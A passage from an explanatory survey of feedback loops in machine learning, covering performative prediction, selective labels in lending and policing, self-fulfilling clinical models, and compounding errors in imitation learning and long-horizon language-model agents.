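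For a convex loss with d parameters, Farina and Perdomo's method comes within τ of stability after roughly d·ln(1/τ) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With 10 parameters and τ = 0.001, that is about 70. The number of deployments the earlier approach needs grows like 1/τ for strongly convex losses (about a thousand here) and 1/τ² for other convex losses (about a million). Farina and Perdomo also prove that at high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case. But for a network with a billion parameters, the formula gives billions of deployments, so the advantage applies to small models.

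They also show that if ρ is at most 1 and the other 2020 conditions hold, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model. This works even at ρ = 1, where the original theorem no longer guarantees that retraining converges.

### When the world is also moving

Lee and Zrnic also study retraining when a share α_t of the data would have arrived whatever the model predicted. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the current stable model by at most (1 − α_t)ρ instead of ρ. With ρ = 1.5 and half of the data coming from outside the loop, the factor is at most 0.75. Outside data can therefore stabilise retraining in the same way as a penalty.

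If the outside data keep changing, the stable model also moves, and retraining has to follow it. When the stable model moves one unit per round and the factor is 0.75, the deployed model may end up as far as 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 units behind. Without feedback, it would be at most one unit behind. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss is at most proportional to the starting distance plus the total distance the stable model travels. Frequent retraining therefore works badly in a world that changes direction every round. Excess loss compares the deployed model with the stable one, so a low value does not mean high accuracy.

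### How strongly do real predictions move outcomes?

The clearest measurement comes from web search. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before volunteers saw them. It recorded about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42 percent, and moving it down two places reduced clicks by more than half. When the extension combined a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes, the drop was 66 percent. The effect was larger on Bing, but the volunteers used it too rarely for a precise estimate.

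Because the order was random, these differences come from position, not from better pages appearing higher up. They support Hardt's view that a model's influence on clicks can be too large to treat as a small correction. Calculating the feedback strength a would also require knowing how much a change in the predicted clicks alters a page's position, and how much the resulting clicks alter the next prediction.

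The study's wider purpose was to measure performative power, which is how much a platform can change outcomes by changing its algorithm, averaged over its users. The researchers had in mind the European Commission's 2.42 billion euro fine against Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. *Performative Power* (2022) derives a smaller estimate from an earlier study of search advertising. An advertisement in the top slot received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than it would have in the second slot, an increase of 21 percent. That study didn't randomise positions, so the estimate depends on how well it separated the effect of position from differences between the advertisements.

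Recommendations can also change what people look for. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) describes another browser extension, which varied what volunteers saw when they opened a new tab. Each volunteer used several versions in five-day blocks, which allowed a comparison of each person's browsing with and without the suggested pages.

Schools that predict a student will struggle usually aim to make the prediction wrong by helping the student. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. The experiments tested the warnings and the schools' responses together, so they don't show how much of the benefit depends on accurate predictions.

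Wisconsin used a system from 2012 to 2023 to estimate pupils' chances of graduating on time. Farina and Perdomo cite it as a real case in which pupils just on the at-risk side of a cutoff were more likely to graduate than those just on the other side, but they do not say how large the difference was. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically collect data on what they did, so it is difficult to say what would have caused such a difference.

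The evidence is therefore limited, and most of the precise figures concern clicks. Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice", but they cite only three studies, one each from medicine, education and online search. These show that the assumption can fail, but not how often. None of the studies described here followed a model through several rounds of prediction, response and retraining, which a direct test of the convergence results would require.

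Ordinary data are a poor substitute for experiments. If a model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, two pupils with identical records receive the same score, and nobody can observe what would have happened to one of them with a different score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that developers can sometimes separate the effect of a prediction from that of the inputs if they store every prediction and the model adds some randomness or rounds its scores into a few categories. Rounding helps because pupils with nearly identical records can then receive different scores. Hardt's method of comparing successive rounds of retraining needs no experiment, but it fails if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds, as both probably do on a real platform.

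## Why does a deployed model often not see its own mistakes?

Many predictions lead to decisions that determine whether anyone records the outcome. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them. Researchers call this partial feedback. Under partial feedback, a model's mistake can persist indefinitely, even if the prediction doesn't affect how people behave, because decisions based on the mistake prevent anyone from collecting evidence against it.

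### A lender that never finds out

Suppose a lender's model estimates that 40 percent of a group of applicants would repay a loan, when in fact 80 percent would. The lender earns £100 when a borrower repays and loses £100 when one defaults, so it lends only if the estimate is above 50 percent. It rejects the whole group and then retrains the model on data that contain nothing about them, so the estimate stays at 40 percent.

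If the model instead estimated an 80 percent chance of repayment when the true chance was 40 percent, the lender would grant the loans, see most of them default and lower the estimate. Partial feedback therefore tends to preserve mistakes that lead to rejection. It also makes the model look better than it is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests on accepted applicants overestimate a credit model's accuracy, because those are the applicants it considered least risky.

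*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gave this kind of data its name. Labels are selective when decision-makers' choices determine which outcomes appear in the data. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge grants bail. Anyone comparing an algorithm with the judges has to guess what the jailed defendants would have done. Released defendants with similar records are an unreliable guide, because the judge may have noticed something missing from the records.

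### Learning that stops too early

The lender faces a simple version of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A program repeatedly chooses between options and learns only the reward of the one it chose. A greedy program always picks the option with the best average so far. Suppose one option always pays 50p, and another pays £1 three times in four and nothing otherwise. The greedy program tries each once. If the better option pays nothing the first time, which has a probability of 1/4, the program never returns to it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) discusses an example with the same one-in-four risk and traces the failure to partial feedback. If the program received both rewards in every round, it would soon find the better option.

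A greedy program may never find the best choice, however long it runs, which *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (2021) calls incomplete learning. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that greedy programs typically run this risk in simple bandits, even if they start with many samples of each option. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that they can do well when there are very many options, because several are then nearly as good as the best and a greedy program quickly settles on one of them. That may be good enough for choosing between advertisements, but it doesn't help the applicants in the example, because finding good borrowers in other groups doesn't change the estimate for theirs.

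Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove that a learner that adjusts its choices in small steps usually fails too, even though it never abandons an option completely. Suppose a firm's average sales are 1 + 3x, where x is the amount of advertising, and advertising costs x²/2. The most profitable amount is x = 3. A firm that believes sales are 3 + 2x will choose x = 2 and expect sales of 7. Actual sales will average 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, so the firm's forecast is right even though its estimates of both numbers in the formula are wrong. Its average profit is 5, when it could be 5.5.

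To discover the mistake, the firm would have to vary its advertising. The precision of its estimate of the slope depends on the sum of squared differences between its past choices and their average. As its beliefs settle, its choices vary less and provide less information about the slope. Kaji and colleagues show that this sum stays finite under two mild conditions, so the firm almost never learns the true slope. The conditions are that the firm's choice changes smoothly with its beliefs and responds to changes in the slope that the firm cannot detect from its current data. The result holds even though the firm uses the right kind of model, updates it by Bayes' rule and starts with no fixed prejudice. A rule that aims for a fixed level of sales violates the second condition, so a firm that follows it may learn the true slope.

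The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), considers a decision-maker that also values what an experiment will teach it. This decision-maker still ends up with a wrong slope in nearly all cases, and knows from the start that it will. Once its estimate is close, it would lose more by experimenting further than it would gain from a better estimate. So incomplete learning is not always a design fault, although it is a bad choice when the remaining mistake is as large as the lender's.

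### Patrols follow records and records follow patrols

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated police in Oakland, California, using PredPol to look for drug crime. PredPol forecasts crime from the times and places of past incidents, and in the simulation it repeatedly sent patrols back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain this result with an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

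One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. The model assumes that an officer finds crime at its true rate in either area and that the department keeps only a count. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

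If the two areas have the same crime rate, chance and the starting balls determine the long-run split of patrols. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52 percent of the crime.

That limit can take an extremely long time to reach. At these rates, the ratio of black to red balls grows like the eleventh root of the number of black balls, so recorded crime must increase about 30-billion-fold to move the urn from an even split to 90 percent black. The shift is faster when the rates differ more or old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues also simulated pairs of Oakland neighbourhoods for 1,000 days, with each ball having a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, and the patrols converged on the busier area.

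Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to three pairs of areas. The Oakland figures are estimated drug-use incidents per day.

| Crime rates | Busier area's share of crime (%) | Its patrols, discoveries only (%) | Discoveries weighted 90%, reports 10% (%) | Equal weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
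| 11% and 10% | 52.4 | 100 | 62.4 | 53.6 |
| Oakland, 3.69 and 2.82 | 56.7 | 100 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| Oakland, 3.69 and 2.36 | 61.0 | 100 | 85.5 | 65.9 |

With equal weights, the distortion is at most five points, so the type of crime matters a lot. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses report about 80 percent of the crimes that come to police attention, while police at the scene report about 6 percent. The loop should therefore be much weaker for burglary than for drug possession, which has no victim to call the police.

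Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records before they reach the program. If the department sends 90 percent of patrols to A and 10 percent to B, it keeps only 10 percent of the crimes patrols discover in A and 90 percent of those they discover in B. When the crime rates are equal, both areas then contribute the same amount, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. The corrected urn converges to the true ratio. In simulations with PredPol, the corrected forecasts were noisy but fluctuated around the right share. The correction discards most of the data, and it can't create records for an area that patrols never visit. Ensign and colleagues also warn that it may fail if discoveries and reports don't follow true crime rates.

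The main criticism is that PredPol's users don't use it to forecast drug crime. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) say that most such systems use crimes reported by the public. They analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target areas drawn up by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. There were roughly twice as many arrests in the target areas on the algorithm's days, but the areas it chose also had a higher crime rate.

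This is evidence against an immediate bias compared with human analysts, but it is weak evidence on whether a feedback loop exists. The trial alternated between the two methods within the same divisions for six to eight months, so any distortion in the crime records could have affected both. The trial also could not show whether arrests were biased under both methods. The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders carried out the research.

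A co-author of the Oakland simulation replies in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that public reports are unrepresentative too, because some communities report less crime. A simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues supports this. Forecasts based on victims' reports placed too few hotspots in districts where people seldom report crime. This bias is in the outside signal, though, and would exist without any feedback.

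Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, tested whether the older practice of sending patrols to recent hotspots avoids the problem. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting rates. Both PredPol and the hotspot method concentrated patrols over time. On average, PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings and divided patrols most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. In some settings the loop sent more police to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. The researchers warn that PredPol's advantage might not last in a longer simulation. Simulated patrols also detected crimes without preventing any, so the study cannot show how real patrols would change crime. The results suggest that the loop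 comes from how police collect the data, and that using a simple forecasting method does not prevent it.

### Warnings that look false and prognoses that come true

Doctors usually see what happens to every patient, but only under the treatment they chose. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays stable, the warning looks like a false alarm. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 60 percent risk without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. Only about 30 of them then develop dangerously low blood pressure, so the model appears to have predicted twice the actual risk.

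Retraining on these outcomes builds the mistake into the next model, which will estimate a 30 percent risk for similar patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a health service that sees little influenza after a vaccination campaign and concludes that it no longer needs to vaccinate. The paper also proves that the scores may settle or oscillate with further retraining, and scores that settle can still lead to poor treatment. In an example from *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022), a patient has a 50 percent risk without treatment and 10 percent with full treatment. A score of 30 percent prompts a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30 percent, so the score is accurate even though the patient is undertreated.

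These results are theoretical. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, researchers have developed and tested methods for updating clinical models mainly on research databases, so there is little evidence on how the problem develops in working hospitals.

A model that leads doctors to withhold treatment can harm patients and still look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so withholding it shortens these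 patients' lives, and their early deaths match the model's prediction.

The table adds invented survival rates and assumes two groups of equal size. The last row shows the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Ranking patients at random would give an AUC of 0.5.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours, alive after six months | 70% | 70% |
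| Fast-growing tumours, alive after six months | 50% | 30% |
| All patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model's ranking becomes more accurate because the patients it ranked lower now die sooner. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would consider the model a success.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under simple conditions. Patients fall into two groups, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, the model now leads it to treat only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats those with the better prognosis and the treatment helps both groups, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. If it previously treated everyone, the group that loses treatment does worse. The proof doesn't cover hospitals whose earlier decisions already varied between patients, as most probably did. In simulations within the same simple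 setting, harmful models of this kind appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

A model's AUC can fall because patients are doing better. If a hospital that treated nobody starts treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the model ranks patients less accurately.

Calibration is how closely predicted rates match actual rates. In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would show that something had changed, because the model predicts 50 percent survival for a group in which 30 percent survive. It would not show whether the change was good, because predictions also stop matching outcomes when a change in treatment helps patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it either left treatment unchanged or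 changed it only where treatment makes no difference. They recommend measuring patients' outcomes instead, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns which clinicians have access to the model.

### Buying the missing evidence

The lender can correct its mistake by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject. Suppose 1,000 people from the group apply each month, the lender accepts 2 percent of them, or 20, and its estimated repayment rate of 40 percent carries as much weight as 100 past loans. On average 16 of the 20 borrowers repay, so the estimate rises to 56/120, or 47 percent, after one month and 72/140, or 51 percent, after two. The lender then lends to the whole group, and a month later the estimate is 76 percent.

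Lending to everyone in the group earns £60,000 a month, since the average profit per loan is 0.8 × £100 − 0.2 × £100 = £60. If the original estimate had been right, the 20 random loans would have lost an average of £20 each, or £400 a month in total. Exploration is cheap here because the possible mistake is large and the group applies often. For a group of 50 applicants a month, 2 percent is one loan a month, and correcting the estimate would take about three years.

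Such loans cost real lenders more. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes data from the German lender Kreditech, which granted loans to 1,967 of 59,593 applicants without scoring them. These borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of customers accepted in the usual way. Defaulting may also harm the borrowers.

A hospital can have doctors treat some patients without seeing the model's score, then retrain the model only on those held-out patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues study this for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Held-out patients still get the best ordinary care, but doctors will miss some who need aspirin. The group must be large enough to make the new score accurate, but no larger than necessary, because its members go without the score's benefit. Under the paper's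 assumptions, the total harm across N patients can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times as large would have 100 times the harm, or a tenth as much per person. If the score stays biased, the harm per person stays the same however large the population. The researchers therefore argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice. Retraining on patients who received a score but no treatment isn't enough, because the score influenced which patients went untreated.

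Reweighting needs no new experiment if the existing decisions varied enough. It weights each recorded outcome by the inverse of its chance of being recorded, so a loan from a group with a 2 percent acceptance rate counts 50 times. One unlucky default in that group also counts 50 times, which makes the estimates noisy. Reweighting can't help with groups that had no chance of being accepted. Kozodoi and colleagues add that the recorded data must include the factors behind the decisions. If loan officers reject people because of a court judgment that isn't among the model's inputs, the weights will be wrong.

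Recommender systems and search engines can reweight clicks in the same way. Given the 42 percent drop in the browser experiment described earlier, a click on Google's second result would need about 1.7 times the weight of a click on the first for a fair comparison.

Lenders have also tried filling in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, a form of pseudo-labelling. In the example, this would label the rejected group as likely defaulters and confirm the mistake. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more careful version, tested it on randomly approved loans, and concluded that such methods have only modest potential to improve a credit model. Correcting the evaluation worked better. Profit rose by about 8 percent when they used prior knowledge about rejected applicants to estimate a model's accuracy and set the acceptance rate accordingly.

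Causal outcome models estimate what would happen to a patient with and without treatment, not just what will happen. If radiotherapy raises survival from 65 to 70 percent for patients with slow-growing tumours and from 30 to 50 percent for those with fast-growing ones, a hospital with limited places would treat the second group, because they benefit more. But a hospital that has always treated everyone cannot estimate these benefits from its own records, because it has none of untreated patients. It needs a randomised trial, or records from elsewhere that include every important reason for the doctors' treatment choices.

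## Why do errors build up within a single task?

A model's mistakes can affect its next steps in the same task. A self-driving car steers from wherever its last action left it, and a language model continues its own earlier text. One mistake can therefore put a model in a situation that its training did not cover, where another mistake is more likely. How quickly errors build up depends largely on whether the model can detect a mistake and recover from it.

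### Leaving the expert's path

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's recorded actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning in which each situation is an input and the expert's action is its label. Suppose a car learns from a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. The recordings never show how to steer back from the verge. If the car drifts towards the verge, its inputs no longer resemble its training data, so it steers worse and may drift further.

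Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the model chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. In the worst case, the first mistake leaves the model lost until the end. It costs up to T if it happens at step 1, T − 1 at step 2, and so on. If ε is the same at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

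ε·(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε·T(T + 1)/2

The general bound on the extra loss is εT², which also covers models that make most of their mistakes early. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra loss would be at most εT.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which mistakes do grow this fast. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the model's own output. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the paper's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. Without compounding, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

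### Labels for the model's own wrong turns

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new model, and return to step 2.

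The situations in step 2 are on-policy data because the current model produced them. When the car drifts towards the verge, the driver labels that view "steer left", so the next model's training data includes an example of how to recover.

With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within three steps, u is about 3. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 percent, the extra cost is at most about 3, whereas the bound for plain imitation is 1,000, which means failure at every step. But if one wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation. DAgger also needs a model that can imitate the expert well in all the situations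 collected, and the number of training rounds grows roughly with uT.

Having an expert label every mistake is expensive, but for language models that act as agents, a stronger model can do the labeling. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies this idea to software tasks, using a teacher with 30 billion parameters and students with 4 and 8 billion.

### When plain imitation is enough

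Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning often does better than the quadratic bound, which describes the worst case. They assume that the family of models includes one that matches the expert, that the model uses the same parameters at every step, and that training minimises the logarithmic loss that language models use. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the total reward for a task has a fixed maximum, the expected shortfall does not grow with the length of the task. If each step can instead earn a reward of up to 1, the shortfall grows in proportion to T.

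Long demonstrations help because they include more steps where a wrong model's actions can differ from the expert's. Suppose a candidate model would depart from the expert at some point in 5 percent of runs. The chance that it matches 100 complete demonstrations is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. A model that matches all 100 is therefore likely to follow the expert from start to finish in most new runs, however long the task is. With more candidate models, training needs more demonstrations. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. The results for language generation were similar but less clear.

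The guarantee fails when no model in the family can match the expert, as when a small model imitates a much larger one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between the texts a model writes and those it should write. They prove that next-token training can pick a model whose squared distance exceeds that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the length of the text. Other methods could avoid this factor in principle, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid it altogether, even for a simple class of models.

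Continuous actions such as steering angles are harder to imitate than words or chess moves, because a copied angle is almost always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, but a smooth, deterministic imitator's error still grows exponentially with the length of the task. The demonstrations fit two different systems, and an imitator that copies the expert closely destabilises one of them. In the paper's simulation, applying no control at all eventually worked better than every learned policy. Committing to several actions at a time reduced the problem, and sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent it.

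### Must long answers go wrong?

Researchers call the mismatch between a language model's training text and its own output exposure bias. In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that this dooms models that write one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance ε of being wrong and no error is ever put right, an answer of T tokens is correct with probability

(1 − ε)^T

At ε = 1 percent, that is 37 percent after 100 steps and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

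Even on these assumptions, a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that the chance of success falls to one half after ln 0.5/ln(1 − ε) steps, where ε is the error rate per step. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1 percent and 693 at 0.1 percent.

Allowing for repair changes the result more. Let c(t) be the chance that the work is in a correct state after t steps, and let r be the chance that a model in a wrong state repairs it at the next step. Then

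c(t+1) = (1 − ε)·c(t) + r·(1 − c(t))

and c settles at r/(r + ε). The table starts from a correct state with ε = 1 percent.

| Chance of repair per step | Correct after 10 steps (%) | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 37 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 91 | 57 | 50 |
| 10% | 94 | 91 | 91 |
| 50% | 98 | 98 | 98 |

If a model has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step and a 10 percent chance of repairing an existing one, it will be in a correct state about 91 percent of the time, even in a very long task. Its chance of completing 100 steps without ever making an error is still only 37 percent, so repair helps only if past mistakes do no lasting harm. A programmer can rewrite a faulty function, but an agent that has paid the wrong person or deleted the only copy of a file may be unable to undo it. Repair also requires some sign of the mistake, such as a failed test or a contradiction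 with the question, and a wrong running total may give no sign because it looks much like a right one.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects on different grounds, arguing that most tokens are easy. It cites an estimate that only about 9 percent are key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, whose correctness depends on distant context. But if that share stays constant, the chance of success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Avoiding exponential decay this way requires key tokens to become rarer as the text gets longer.

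Models do repair some errors partway through an answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on school mathematics problems. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model planted an error in them, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued. The planted errors reduced the share of problems solved from 96.4 to 89.3 percent for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, from 96.4 to 43.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 88.0 to 10.8 percent for the small Command R7B. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, because they are not ones it would naturally make.

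### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

If agents never recovered from errors and failed at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square their chance of success. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that this pattern roughly described agents' results on software tasks, with length measured by the time a person would need. He has since changed his mind, and argues in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next moment given success so far, falls during a task.

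*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks models complete 80 percent of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. This suggests that the hazard, the risk of failing at each moment, is not constant, because a constant hazard would make the first group only ln 0.5/ln 0.8, or 3.1, times shorter.

But the average hazard across many tasks can fall even if agents do not recover from mistakes or become more reliable as they work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails at 10 percent of steps on half of its tasks and at 1 percent on the other half. The average hazard is 5.5 percent at the first step. After 20 steps, most of the runs on hard tasks have failed, and the average hazard among the remaining runs is 2.2 percent,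 even though the hazard within each task has not changed.

Researchers can avoid this problem by making the same kind of task longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did so with 10,664 runs and found that exponential decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. Agents can also break down suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes this in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the model running out of room for text.

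### When earlier errors make new ones likelier

The formula (1 − ε)^T also assumes that one error doesn't change the chance of another. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

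Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake did not count against later turns. Accuracy still fell as the conversation grew. To find out whether length alone was responsible, they replaced the model's past answers with records containing a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in large and small models alike. They call this effect self-conditioning, and argue that it happens because models learn to produce likely continuations, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

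Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, and because the software removes the working from earlier turns, so the model approaches each new turn more independently. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it, while GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy.

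An error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number the records in a ledger with reasoning turned off. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's earlier output, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. The model could follow a correct count, but nothing in its own text indicated that the count was wrong.

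Evidence from agents is harder to interpret, because difficult tasks cause both more errors and more failures. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1 percent of runs with no failed actions, but in only 6.7 percent of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least two fifths of the text. To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers stopped runs partway and inserted either failed actions or neutral text of the same length, leaving the simulated house and the number of remaining actions unchanged. Three failed actions lowered success by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, and neutral text lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9. Across all the comparisons, failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did, which is much less than the 33.4-point gap in the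 raw figures.

Wang and colleagues also report a large gap for stronger models. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5 percent of ALFWorld runs without errors and 33.3 percent of runs with errors, but this comparison does not control for task difficulty. They then trained Qwen3-8B with an extra reward for actions the simulation could carry out. Success rose to 41.2 percent, compared with 31.2 percent after training on task success alone, and the share of error text fell from 8.7 to 2.8 percent.

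Deleting old mistakes is another remedy. It improved success in ALFWorld, and Sinha and colleagues got longer correct runs by showing the model only its most recent turns. That works for a running total because the model needs only the latest figure. In other tasks, an agent that forgets a failed attempt may try it again. *The Horizon Gap* also warns that an agent that compresses its history may drop a safety rule that has not come up recently. Memory that lasts beyond one task has the opposite risk, because an agent can carry a mistaken note into later work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists persistent state among six challenges for long-running agents.

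### When a model treats its own guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that remains even if a model has learned to predict an expert perfectly. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on records of the expert learns that the chosen box always contains the prize. When the model plays without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will win, although the true chance is one half. The paper calls this a delusion, because the model treats its own choice as if someone who knew where the prize was had made it.

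Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. After watching an expert act, the right way to update beliefs about θ is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ)·P(a | θ)·P(o | θ, a)

After its own action, the model should leave out the middle factor, because it chose without knowing θ:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ)·P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself.

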